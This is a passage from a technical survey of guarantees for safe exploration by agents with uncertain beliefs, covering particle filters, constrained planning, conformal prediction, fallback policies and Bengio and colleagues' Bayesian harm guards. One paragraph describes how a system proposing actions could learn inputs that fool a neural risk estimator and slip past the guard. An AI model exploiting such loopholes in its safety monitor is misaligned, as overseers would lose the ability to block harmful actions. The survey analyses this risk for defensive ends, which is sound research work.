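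Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, prove one. The planner simulates $N$ particles forward from the initial belief and weights each by how well it predicts the observations. Let $d$ be the largest ratio of the exact posterior to the distribution from which the particles came. For any function between 0 and 1, including $\rho(\theta)$ for a fixed plan, the weighted average of the particles is within $\lambda$ of the exact average with probability at least

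$$1-3\exp\!\left(-N\Big(\frac{\lambda}{d}-\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big)^2\right),$$

provided that $\lambda>d/\sqrt N$.

This guarantee is additive, so it requires many particles when harm is rare. After the rover reads "firm", $d$ is $0.9/0.82\approx 1.1$, and an error of at most 0.005 with 99 percent confidence takes about 550,000 particles. After "loose", a rarer reading, $d$ is $0.9/0.18=5$, and the number rises to 11 million. These figures are far too high for the rover, because the theorem has to hold for every function in that range. A standard large-sample calculation for the rover suggests that about 7,300 particles are enough after "loose". Both calculations show that the particles are least reliable just after a surprising observation, when the agent may most need an accurate belief.

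The main theorems of Lim and colleagues are about reward. The researchers replace the original problem with one in which each state is a set of particles, and prove that the values of the best actions in the two problems are probably close if there are enough particles. The number of particles needed does not depend directly on the number of possible states, but it is very sensitive to how many steps ahead the agent plans. A designer could include harm as a large negative reward, and the theorems would then cover the combined total, but not a separate limit on the probability of harm.

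Another theorem by Lim and colleagues shows that an agent planning with particles earns nearly the best possible expected reward in the real environment, assuming it updates its belief on real observations with an exact Bayesian update. The theorem covers errors from sampling possible futures during planning, but not errors in the belief from which planning starts. In their simulations, they update that belief with a separate particle filter that uses more particles than the planner does.

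### Compressed histories and nearby beliefs

An agent can also plan without computing a belief. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) call a summary of the agent's history an information state if it is enough to predict the expected reward of each action and the next value of the summary itself. The exact belief and the full history both qualify. They prove that a summary with approximately these properties leads to a policy whose expected total reward is within a bounded distance of the best. The agent can learn such a summary from data, without the model that Bayes' rule requires.

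The definition does not require an information state to predict harm. Subramanian and colleagues give an example in which the state has two independent parts and only the first affects the reward. The first part alone is then a perfect information state, so the agent can discard the second without losing any reward. If the second part determines whether the agent comes to irreversible harm, the agent has discarded all the information it needs to predict that harm. The designer would have to require the information state to predict harm as well.

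Lee and colleagues do include costs in their analysis. Their agent, as described earlier, keeps a finite set of sampled beliefs and jumps to a nearby one after each exact update. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the furthest it ever jumps, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the belief error. Their theorem bounds the difference between the best reward in the original problem and the best reward that the planner computes in the approximate one:

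$$|V^*-\hat V^*|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\,(\tau-\tau\gamma+C_{\max})\,R_{\max}}{\tau\,(1-\gamma)^3}\;\varepsilon_1.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the largest reward and cost in one step, and $\tau$ is the amount by which the designer could lower the cost limit and still have a policy that meets it. With $\gamma=0.95$ and the other constants equal to 1, $\varepsilon_1$ is multiplied by 7,980.

The proof shows where this number comes from. No policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)=20$ in total, so one jump changes the value by at most $20\,\varepsilon_1$. The agent jumps after every step, and adding up the discounted effects gives $380\,\varepsilon_1$. To handle the cost limit, Lee and colleagues multiply each step's cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward. The weight can be as high as 20, so the combined reward and cost of one step can be as large as 21. Multiplying by this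 factor gives $380\times 21=7{,}980$.

The factor multiplying the belief error $\varepsilon$ is about 16,000. Since the total reward is at most 20, the bound is uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00125. A strict limit makes the bound looser, because costs can't be negative, so $\tau$ can't exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.01 and $\tau=0.01$, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon_1$ rises to about 760,000.

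The theorem also doesn't cover the cost that the agent incurs when it runs the resulting policy. The additive bound can cover this when the cost is the probability of harm. From any point on, the policy has a probability of harm between 0 and 1 in each environment, so a jump that changes the belief by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the estimated risk by at most $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ jumps, the true probability of harm exceeds the planner's estimate by at most $T\varepsilon$. For this bound to keep the total error to at most 0.01 over a hundred steps, each jump could change the belief by at most 0.0001.

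Lee and colleagues compared estimated and actual costs in a simulation where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The cost is the cart's distance from the middle of the track.

| Cost limit | Planner's estimate | Average cost incurred |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.5 | 30.2 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 16.0 |
| 30 | 30.0 | 7.0 |

The estimates were far too high, by a factor of more than four in the last case, so the agent stayed well within its limit but gave up reward that the limit would have allowed. The theorem does not ensure that errors will be on the cautious side.

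### Why planners choose underestimated risks

Even if the planner is as likely to overestimate risk as to underestimate it, the plan it chooses is likely to be one whose risk it has underestimated. It rejects plans whose risk it overestimates, so those errors cause no harm, but it may carry out plans whose risk it underestimates. Risky plans also often earn more reward, which makes the planner more likely to choose them when they appear to be within the risk limit.

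Suppose ten plans each have a 5 percent risk of harm and earn more than any safe plan. The planner runs 16 independent simulations of each plan and accepts the plan if none ends in harm. The fraction of simulations that end in harm equals the true risk on average, and each plan passes with probability 0.44. But the probability that at least one of the ten passes is 0.997, so a planner with a risk limit of 1 percent almost always carries out a plan with five times the allowed risk.

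A planner can underestimate the risk of the actions it chooses even when its beliefs are well calibrated. For example, it might rate a hundred actions at a 1 percent risk when 90 are harmless and ten have a 10 percent risk. These ratings are perfectly calibrated, since the average risk is 1 percent. But if the ten risky actions are shortcuts that earn more reward, the planner will choose them, and its real risk will be ten times its estimate.

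An exact posterior avoids this problem, at least on average over the prior. It is already conditioned on everything the planner knows, including which actions are shortcuts, so choosing among plans gives no new information about their risks. The two bounds at the start of this section also avoid the problem, because they hold for all plans at once. It can still affect a guarantee that holds only for one plan chosen in advance, like the one Lim and colleagues give for the average of a single function.

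For a fixed list of plans, the designer can repair the guarantee by dividing the permitted probability of error among the plans. The guarantee's probability of error falls exponentially with the number of particles, $N$, so the required $N$ grows only logarithmically with the number of plans. Covering 64 plans instead of one takes about 50 percent more particles. Enwerem and colleagues' controller also compares 64 candidates at each step, all on the same 16 particles, but it then blends them into a new plan and improves that plan at later steps. Repeated improvement can steer the plan towards positions that look safe only because no particle represents the danger.

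Designers can introduce the same bias by sharpening the posterior. In experiments by van der Vaart and colleagues, agents earned more reward when this was done. At the extreme, an agent keeps only the most probable hypothesis. On an exploration task, a group of agents that each did this outperformed agents that used the full posterior. A rover tuned this way would assume firm soil from the start and cross without probing.

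The problem is harder for a guard that has to approve another system's proposals. Bengio and colleagues, whose guard takes the highest risk estimate among plausible hypotheses, warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The rover example suggests why. After one "firm" reading, the guard blocks the crossing because the probability of loose soil is 0.012, still above the guard's threshold of 0.005. If an error of 0.008 in the belief lowers that probability to 0.004, the guard drops the hypothesis and its risk estimate falls by a factor of 200, from 0.2 to 0.001.

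Bengio and colleagues expect that a practical guard would have to use a neural network to estimate the posterior, and they list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. Such networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them, and a system that learns which proposals get approved could discover such inputs without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the system proposing actions "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

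## Guarantees that do not need an accurate posterior

A designer who doubts the accuracy of a neural network's posterior can test the agent's behavior directly. Even an agent with flawed belief updates has a definite probability of harm averaged over the prior. To estimate it, the designer repeatedly draws a parameter $\theta$ from the prior, simulates the agent in the corresponding environment until the end of the horizon, and records whether harm occurred. The test does not require an exact posterior because each simulation uses a known $\theta$.

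### Testing the finished policy

If a policy's average probability of harm is $\bar\rho$, then $n$ independent runs all end without harm with probability $(1-\bar\rho)^n$. For a policy that breaks a limit of 0.01, this is less than $0.99^n$, and

$$0.99^{298}\approx 0.0500\,4,\qquad 0.99^{299}\approx 0.0495.$$

If the designer accepts a policy only after 299 runs without harm, a policy with a risk above 0.01 has less than a 5 percent chance of being accepted. In this sense, 299 harmless runs support a limit of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence. At the same confidence, a limit of $\Delta$ takes roughly $3/\Delta$ harmless runs, and a limit of 0.001 takes 2,995.

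The rover that squares its posterior and plans nine crossings after a "firm" reading has an average risk of about 0.016 over the prior, so it would pass all 299 runs of the test less than 1 percent of the time.

The test also rejects many safe policies. Crossing once, and only after a "firm" reading, has an average risk of 0.0028, yet this policy gets through 299 runs without harm only 43 percent of the time. If the designer allows one harmful run, the test needs 473 runs, and the policy passes 62 percent of the time. The designer has to choose between these rules before the first run, because someone who keeps adding runs until a policy passes will eventually pass an unsafe one. Testing many policies also lets unsafe ones through. Out of 100 unsafe candidates, up to five would pass on average. To keep the chance of accepting any of them below 5 percent, the designer needs 757 harmless runs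 from each candidate.

Every simulated run comes from the prior and the simulator, so adding runs cannot reveal the danger of a kind of soil that the designer left out. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about scenario optimization, which samples environments from a distribution and enforces the constraint in each of them. This limits the probability of a violation under that distribution, but it does not certify a fixed environment that came from somewhere else. A designer can do a little better by testing each kind of soil separately. A policy that crosses after one "firm" reading has a risk of 0.02 on loose soil, so it would complete 299 runs there without a failure only about one time in 420. But this protects the rover only on the soils that the designer listed.

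The test also averages over everything the agent might observe, so a policy that ignores a rare warning can pass. To test the risk after the warning, the designer needs 299 runs in which the warning appears. That takes about 6,000 runs in total if it appears in one run out of twenty, and about three million if it appears in one out of 10,000. Keeping only the simulated runs that match what the agent has observed is a way of sampling from the exact posterior, which is the computation the test was supposed to avoid.

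The agent can learn during a run without invalidating the test, because the update rule is part of the policy being tested. If engineers retrain the network after the test, they have a different policy and need new runs. They also need new runs if they send the agent on a longer mission than they simulated.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding the next value in a series, uses a score for how close each run came to disaster, which a yes-or-no test does not measure. The score might be the negative of the smallest clearance between a robot and an obstacle, so that higher scores are worse.

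Suppose engineers have scores from $n$ runs and want a bound on the next one. If all $n+1$ scores are equally likely to come in any order, which statisticians call exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from lowest to highest. It is therefore no higher than the $r$-th lowest of the old scores with probability at least $r/(n+1)$. To get a bound that fails with probability at most $\delta$, the engineers take

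$$r=\big\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\big\rceil .$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and 99 runs, $r$ is 99, so the bound is the worst score so far. With fewer runs, the method gives no bound at this level. The scores can have any distribution, and the engineers don't need to know it.

The 1 percent is an average over possible sets of 99 runs as well as over the next run. Once the engineers have their 99 scores, the true probability of exceeding the bound is fixed, and it may be higher than 1 percent. For continuous scores, it is higher in $0.99^{99}$, or 37 percent, of all sets of 99 runs, and in 5 percent of sets it is above 3 percent. If a fleet relies on one set for thousands of missions, that set's probability applies to every mission. Using the worst of 299 scores as the bound reduces the share of sets with a true probability above 1 percent from 37 percent to 5 percent, by the same calculation as in the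 test of a finished policy.

Independent runs of a fixed policy in similar environments are exchangeable, but a learning agent's runs usually aren't, because each run changes what the agent does in the next and a new site may differ from all the old ones. Irreversible harm adds another difficulty because a machine destroyed during a real run can't complete its set of runs. Any complete set from a single machine therefore contains no examples of its destruction, so the scores have to come from a fleet or a simulator.

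### A barrier around most of the particles

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) applies conformal prediction within a single mission. The robot doesn't know its exact state, so it represents its belief about that state with particles, which the method uses in place of the earlier runs.

These guarantees build on control barrier functions. Let $h(x)$ be positive when state $x$ is outside the region the robot must avoid, and negative inside it. The controller limits how fast $1/h$ can grow, which forces the robot to slow its approach as it nears the boundary. If the robot's state is known and some available command always meets this limit, the robot stays out of the region with probability 1, even with random disturbances.

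When the state is uncertain, the controller works in short intervals between measurements:

1. It moves each of its $N$ particles forward with its own random disturbance and records the lowest value of $h$ that the particle has reached.
2. It ranks the particles by these values and keeps the best $\lceil (N+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$.
3. It picks the command closest to the one the robot wanted, among those that satisfy the barrier condition for every particle it kept.

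With 2,000 particles and $\delta=0.05$, the method protects 1,901 particles and ignores the worst 99. If a suitable command exists throughout the interval, none of the protected particles enters the region. The proof treats the robot's true state as one more draw from the same distribution, so by the conformal argument the robot stays out of the region with probability at least $1-\delta$.

That last step replaces a formula for the posterior with particles, which must be independent samples from the exact posterior. Vahs and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that it fails when there are few particles. If the particles are sampled from a belief with error $\varepsilon$, the additive bound for approximate beliefs applies again, and the risk can reach $\delta+\varepsilon$.

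The proof also appears to overlook that the controller chooses its command based on the particles and not the true state, so the two are not quite exchangeable. Suppose a hole 10 cm wide lies somewhere on a circular track one metre long, and a robot must take one step. Wherever it steps, it has a 10 percent chance of hitting the hole. With 19 particles for the hole's position, in 99.8 percent of cases the controller can find a spot that misses all 19, and the conformal rule would then put the risk at 5 percent or less, although it is still 10 percent. With thousands of particles, the controller has much less room to exploit gaps between them.

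For a mission with $m$ intervals, Vahs and colleagues give a lower bound of $(1-\delta)^m$ on the probability of staying safe throughout. To get this bound, they also assume that a new measurement never turns a belief that passes the check into one that fails it. They say they never saw this happen in their simulations and experiments. But a "loose" reading does this to the rover's belief, since it raises the probability of loose soil from 0.1 to 0.5.

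To keep the total risk at 5 percent over ten seconds with five measurements a second, the designer needs

$$\delta = 1-0.95^{1/50}\approx 0.001$$

per interval, which takes at least 975 particles. (The paper prints this formula with 0.05 in place of 0.95. That would allow a risk of 5.8 percent per interval and guarantee survival with a probability of only 5 percent, so it is presumably a misprint.)

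The resulting guarantee covers one whole mission, which a designer needs when the first failure is irreversible. Earlier filters of this type bounded the risk at each moment separately. Vahs and colleagues point out that under such a bound, the probability of a safe trajectory can fall towards zero as the mission gets longer.

### A threshold that moves

ConstrainedZero, the planner by Moss and colleagues that predicts future failures with a neural network, uses a variant of conformal prediction called adaptive conformal inference. This variant makes no assumptions about how the data arise, not even exchangeability, but it guarantees much less than standard conformal prediction.

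The planner searches a tree of future beliefs and keeps a separate risk threshold $\hat\Delta(b)$ for each belief $b$, starting at the harm limit $\Delta$. Whenever it updates the estimated risk of an action, it sets $e=1$ if the estimate is above the threshold and $e=0$ otherwise, and then changes the threshold to

$$\hat\Delta(b)+\eta\,(e-\Delta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With $\Delta=0.01$, an estimate above the threshold raises it by $0.99\eta$, and any other estimate lowers it by $0.01\eta$. The threshold therefore settles where about one estimate in a hundred exceeds it.

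This can be made exact. If $E$ of the first $K$ estimates exceed the threshold, the updates change it by $\eta(E-K\Delta)$ in total. The threshold stays roughly between 0 and 1, so

$$\left|\frac{E}{K}-\Delta\right|\ \le\ \frac{1}{\eta K}.$$

Moss and colleagues use $\eta=0.00001$ in their main experiments. With that value, the bound guarantees that the average is within 0.01 of a target of 0.01 only after ten million updates.

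The average is also the wrong quantity for irreversible harm. It counts risk estimates above the threshold rather than actual failures, so a fatal action is never counted if the network predicts a risk of 0.001 for it. Even if the average counted real failures, a rate of 1 percent over a thousand runs would allow all of the first ten to fail, and a rover stranded on its first run has no later runs to improve the average.

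The planner's other rules can only loosen the limit. It selects actions using the larger of $\hat\Delta(b)$ and $\Delta$, so a low threshold never makes it more cautious than the stated limit. It also keeps the threshold at or above the lowest estimated risk among the actions it has tried, so at least one is always available. If every action at some belief has an estimated risk of 0.3, the threshold rises to at least 0.3 and the planner still acts. That is reasonable for an aircraft about to collide, which has to act, but it makes $\Delta$ a target rather than a constraint. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptation may lead to deviations from the desired level of safety, although the planner met its targets in their simulations.

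### Many models, one policy

Another approach, for an agent that doesn't know how its environment works, is to find a policy that is safe in many possible versions of that environment. Vignola and colleagues study an agent whose next state is $f(x,a)$ plus random noise, where $f$ is unknown. The agent learns over episodes of $T$ steps, and the expected total cost of every episode must stay below a limit $C$.

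Before learning starts, the agent draws $M$ functions from a Gaussian process prior. In each episode it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy

$$J_c(\pi,f^i)\ \le\ C-\text{(a safety margin)}\qquad\text{for every sampled function } f^i,$$

where $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ if $f$ is the truth. The safety proof then has two steps.

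The first step shows that at least one of the sampled functions is probably close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues assume that the difference between the true $f$ and the prior mean has a norm of at most $B$ in the function space of the kernel, the same kind of regularity condition as in SafeMDP. Let $p_\zeta$ be the probability that a random function from the process, with the mean subtracted, stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. If the state has $k$ coordinates, each sample is within $\zeta$ of the truth in every coordinate with probability at least $(e^{-B^2/2}p_\zeta)^k$. So some sample is that close, except with probability $\varphi$, if

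$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln \varphi}{\ln\!\big(1-(e^{-B^2/2}\,p_\zeta)^k\big)}.$$

In the second step, they show that a function within $\zeta$ of the truth predicts nearly the right cost. This is where they use the assumption that the noise is Gaussian. If $\zeta$ is small compared with the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise, the two functions produce almost the same distribution of next states. Over a whole episode, the expected costs differ by at most

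$$\frac{\zeta\,\sqrt{k}\;T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step. This is the safety margin. The agent doesn't know which sample is the close one, but its policy satisfies the tightened limit on all of them, so it satisfies the original limit $C$ in the real environment.

This true-parameter guarantee holds in all episodes simultaneously with probability at least $1-2\varphi$. The second $\varphi$ accounts for the confidence intervals that the agent uses to trim its sampled functions as data come in. To ensure that the agent can act safely at the start, the guarantee also assumes that some policy stays below the limit by a margin in every environment that the prior bounds allow.

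The number of samples can be enormous. Suppose $B=1$, $\varphi=0.05$ and $p_\zeta=0.01$.

| Case | Sampled functions needed |
|---|---|
| One coordinate | 493 |
| One coordinate, $B=3$ | about 27,000 |
| Four coordinates | about 2.2 billion |

Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but the proof no longer applies with fewer samples.

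The constraint limits the average cost over runs, not the cost of each run. For irreversible harm, setting a cost of 1 on entry to $H$ makes this a limit on the probability of harm per episode. The total cost then can't exceed 1, which removes one factor of $T$ from the margin. Even so, with $T=100$, $\sigma=0.1$ and one coordinate, a margin of 0.005 requires $\zeta=0.000005$. A random function is extremely unlikely to stay that close to zero everywhere, so $M$ would be far larger than in the table.

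The designer also has to divide the limit among the episodes, as with repeated plans. The theory assumes that the agent is reset after each episode, but a machine that has suffered irreversible harm cannot be reset.

To learn, the agent must follow a policy that satisfies the safety constraints and passes through states where the model is uncertain enough that visiting them is informative. When no safe policy can do this any more, the agent stops exploring and switches to the safe policy with the highest predicted reward. Vignola and colleagues prove that exploration stops after finitely many episodes and that the final policy is nearly as good as any the agent could have reached by gradual changes without leaving the safe set.

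### Switching to a fallback policy

An agent can check each action just before taking it, rather than checking a whole policy in advance, and keep a safe alternative ready. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, SOOPER. Its fallback policy is cautious and usually earns little reward. Engineers might train it in a simulator or from old data. It serves some of the purposes of a mentor, but is a program the agent can run at any step.

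At step $t$, the agent adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate $Q$ of the cost of taking its proposed action and following the fallback policy from then on. It takes the action only if

$$\text{cost so far}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)\ <\ C,$$

and otherwise does what the fallback policy would do. The estimate $Q$ comes from simulating the average model with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the model's uncertainty at every step. Where the agent has few data, the penalty is large and the fallback policy takes over.

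The proof requires confidence intervals that contain the true dynamics with high probability, so that the penalty makes $Q$ an upper bound on the true expected cost. Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise and a bound on the norm of $f$, which determine how large the penalty has to be. The fallback policy must satisfy the limit in every environment the agent initially considers possible. Its cost from any state must also be no higher than that of the best policy that respects the limit.

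The penalty in the theorem is severe. With one state coordinate, $\gamma=0.99$, noise of 0.1, intervals two standard deviations wide on each side and a largest cost of 1 (and a kernel bound no greater than that),

$$\lambda=\frac{0.99}{0.01}\times\frac{2\times 2}{0.1}=3{,}960.$$

A limit of 0.01 requires the model's discounted uncertainty to total less than 0.0000025 over the whole simulated path. An agent held to this requirement would follow its fallback policy for a very long time.

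Wendl and colleagues state that, with high probability, this rule keeps the expected discounted cost of every episode within the limit, but a simple case casts doubt on that. Suppose the model is perfect, the fallback policy is harmless, and each new action has a 0.9 percent chance of causing harm on the next step, at a cost of 1. With a limit of 0.01, every action passes the check, because risks the agent has already survived add nothing to the cost so far. After 100 actions, the probability of harm is 60 percent. If the agent continues, its expected discounted cost is 0.47, about 47 times the limit.

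Discounting makes the check weaker still, because late harm counts for so little.

The undiscounted budget from the execution-risk recursion would avoid both problems. If the budget starts at 0.01, an action with a risk of 0.009 leaves about 0.001, so the fallback policy would take over before a second such action.

SOOPER also uses the fallback policy to speed up learning. A simulated run in the agent's model ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so performance approaches that of the best policy within the limit. Like Vignola and colleagues, they leave learning without resets to future work.

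### How much data a chance constraint needs

The two preceding methods constrain an expected cost. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) instead limit the probability that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget $d$, and they calculate how much data an agent needs to satisfy this chance constraint.

This form handles irreversible harm well despite the discount. If each step spent in $H$ has a cost of 1, a run with harm at step $\tau$ has a total discounted cost of $\gamma^\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total is 36.6 for harm at step 100 and 36.2 for harm at step 101. Only runs with harm by step 100 exceed a budget of 36.4, so the constraint with that budget limits the probability of harm by step 100.

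Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from $n$ samples of every state-action pair. For each pair, it keeps all the distributions that are statistically compatible with the samples, including some that give positive probability to outcomes absent from the samples. It then works backwards through time, tracking how much of the cost budget remains and assuming the worst compatible distribution at every step. This gives an upper bound on the probability that a policy goes over budget.

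The bound holds for all policies at once because the sets of distributions it relies on don't depend on the policy. It therefore avoids the bias towards plans whose risk the planner has underestimated. But it requires more data. With 1,000 state-action pairs, two possible outcomes for each, and 95 percent confidence, showing that an action's immediate risk is at most 0.01 takes about 1,730 harmless samples of that action. Testing one fixed policy takes 299 runs.

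Lu and Yi prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples required is

$$|S|\,|A|\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\omega^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\kappa^2}\right).$$

Here $\omega$ is the permitted loss of reward, and $\kappa$ is how far the comparison policy stays below the harm limit. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The upper bound assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that a planner can solve the resulting optimization problem, which may be hard.

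A strict harm limit makes the second term large, because $\kappa$ can't exceed the limit. With $\gamma=0.99$, a limit of 0.01 and $\kappa=0.005$, the second term is four million samples for each state and action. The first term is the same size when $\omega=0.5$, which is half a percent of the largest possible reward.

These samples come from a generative model, which returns a random next state for any state and action the learner queries. The learner queries every state-action pair, including the fatal ones. If crossing strands a rover one time in five, collecting four million samples of that crossing with real rovers would strand about 800,000 of them. The theorem therefore covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, not harm during data collection. It applies to learning in a simulator or from records of past accidents.

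Lu and Yi also give an algorithm that improves a policy directly from sampled runs, then tests it on fresh runs and accepts it only if the estimated risk is below the limit by a margin. With a harm limit of 0.01 and one constraint, this test needs at least 295,000 runs at 95 percent confidence, about a thousand times as many as the 299-run test, but it can accept a policy even if some runs end in harm. If the test is inconclusive, the algorithm returns no policy.

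The first algorithm was tested on a simulated power network with 14 nodes, a standard test case, in which the agent decides when to charge and discharge a battery. The constraint limited the probability that total overload on the lines would exceed a set amount to 15 percent. The comparison method limits the expected overload strictly enough to imply the same 15 percent limit by Markov's inequality.

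| Samples per state and action | Chance constraint | Expected-cost constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | a policy in 59 of 60 trials | no policy |
| 5,000 | the best permitted policy in all 60 trials, reward 4.464 | no policy |
| 20,000 | not reported here | average reward 4.453 |
| 1,000,000 | not reported here | average reward 4.455 |

The chance constraint needed much less data because the limit on expected overload was far stricter than necessary. The difference in reward was only about 0.2 percent. An overloaded line is also not an irreversible harm, and a limit of 15 percent is much easier to certify than one of 1 percent.

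### What replaces the posterior

| Method | What it relies on instead of an accurate posterior | What it bounds | Harm during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation from the prior | A correct prior and simulator, and a policy that stays fixed after the test | Average probability of harm over the prior | Covered if the simulated runs include the learning |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable runs | The score of the next run, averaged over possible sets of earlier runs | Not covered if learning changes the runs |
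| Vahs and colleagues | Independent samples from the exact posterior, a suitable command at every moment, and measurements that never make a safe belief unsafe | Probability of entering the forbidden region in one mission | Covered for learning about the state, with known dynamics |
| Moss and colleagues | A long series of updates | How often estimated risks exceed a moving threshold | Not covered |
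| Vignola and colleagues | A bound on how irregular the dynamics are, Gaussian noise, a safe starting policy and enough sampled functions | Expected cost of each episode in the real environment | Covered, one episode at a time |
| Wendl and colleagues | Valid confidence intervals, Gaussian noise and a safe fallback policy | Expected discounted cost of each episode, though survived risks appear to escape the check | Covered in the stated theorem |
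| Lu and Yi | Samples of every action in every state, few outcomes per action and a capable planner | Probability that the returned policy goes over its cost budget | Not covered |

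## Simulations in which the belief is exact

Some simulated environments are simple enough for a computer to apply Bayes' rule exactly. If an agent in one of them often comes to harm or barely explores, the fault must lie in the constraint, the planner or the prior, because the inference is exact. Researchers usually also rule out the prior by building the environment to match it.

### Grid worlds with cliffs

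Moldovan and Abbeel began with grids in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. Under the agent's prior, the five heights are equally likely and the squares are independent. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and if it tries a steeper climb, it stays where it is. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of all the neighbouring squares. Each height is therefore either known or still uniformly distributed, so the exact posterior is trivial to compute.

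The agent earns a bonus for every unseen square a move would reveal. Without a safety constraint, it heads for the largest bonus, and in one example its third move takes it into a spot it can't climb out of. With the constraint, the agent at first avoids one drop because it hasn't seen a way back. It explores elsewhere until it has seen a return route, then makes the drop. The method is sometimes too cautious, as in the earlier example where the penalty causes it to estimate a 0.8 chance of success as 0.6.

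Moldovan and Abbeel then generated random grids, from 1,000 grids of 10 by 10 squares to 20 grids of 40 by 40, and varied the share of squares that were walls. The agents with the safety constraint uncovered a larger fraction of the map than those without it. Although the constraint removes options, it prevents many falls into pits, which end exploration early. It could not bring this benefit on a map without pits.

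### A rover on Mars

The same effect appeared when Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on real terrain, a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. Between adjacent squares, it could therefore descend 20 metres but climb only about 1.75 metres, so it could easily enter a crater that it could never leave.

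The prior came from satellite measurements of the area. Under this prior, the heights of the squares were independent and normally distributed. The rover's measurements had normally distributed errors whose standard deviation grew with distance and was about 2 centimetres at 20 metres. Because the prior and the errors were both normal, the exact posterior is also normal and has a simple formula.

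The table shows how long each rover took to plan each step and how much it reduced the entropy of its height map, a measure of its remaining uncertainty.

| Exploration | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious of the other three learned more than twice as much, and the least cautious learned eleven times as much. At a safety level of 1.0, exploration was impossible. A normal distribution gives some probability to every height, so the rover can never be certain that an imperfectly measured route is safe.

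Moldovan and Abbeel also tried the simpler constraint that replaces the uncertain terrain with its average. Even at a safety level of 0.98, this rover did as badly as the unconstrained one, probably for the same reason as with the gate that either always opens or never does. If a slope has a 1 percent chance of being climbable, the rover has a 98 percent chance of climbing it within 400 attempts under the averaged model. Since normal distributions never rule out a climb, almost every crater appears to have an exit.

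The safe planner took 5 to 11 seconds per step, which is short compared with the 16.6 minutes that Moldovan and Abbeel give as the communication delay between Earth and Mars. At a safety level of 0.98, planning all 15,000 steps would take about a day, compared with just under seven hours without the constraint.

These results are weaker evidence of how often a rover would be lost. Moldovan and Abbeel report one figure for each safety level, but not the number of runs or the share that ended with the rover stuck, so the high figure at 0.70 may be partly due to luck. Their algorithm also resets "home" to the rover's current square each time it plans, so it never checks whether the rover can still reach the place where it landed.

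### The exploding bandit

On Mars, the constraint helped the rover explore by keeping it from getting stuck. Bengio and colleagues tested their guards on a task where safety and reward conflict directly. The task is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and has to learn their rewards. Each episode has ten arms and lasts up to 25 steps. If a single reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers meant this to resemble a case where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

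Each arm has ten visible features, each either 0 or 1. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its paying features that equal 1, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The hidden vector has only 1,024 possible values, so the computer can update the probability of each one after every reward. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes such tasks as toy settings where the Bayesian calculations can be exact.

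The agent chooses arms at random, favouring those it expects to pay more. Before each choice, a guard blocks every arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a limit $\Delta$. If it blocks all ten, the episode ends without an explosion. Bengio and colleagues compared four ways to estimate the risk, running 10,000 episodes with each guard:

- the true risk, calculated from the hidden vector, which a real guard would not know;
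- the average risk under the exact posterior;
- the highest risk under any hypothesis in the plausible set, whose size depends on the cut-off $\kappa$;
- the risk under the single cautious hypothesis, although this task breaks two assumptions of the proof behind it, independent observations and distinct hypotheses.

### Why knowing the truth was not enough

The guard that used the true risk prevented almost all explosions when $\Delta$ was small enough, but at $\Delta=0.1$ it allowed many. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action had a risk of 0.1, the probability of an explosion within 25 steps would be

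$$1-0.9^{25}\approx 0.93.$$

Better inference can't improve this guard because its belief is already exact. The mistake is to limit the risk of each action separately when the harm that matters is an explosion at any time in the episode.

The limit permits a risk of 93 percent, but the risk in this task is lower. The explosion threshold is the average reward of the best arm, averaged over random episodes, or about 4.1. Since every arm's average reward is a whole number, only a few levels of risk are possible.

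| Average reward of the arm | Risk of explosion per step | Risk over 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.02 |
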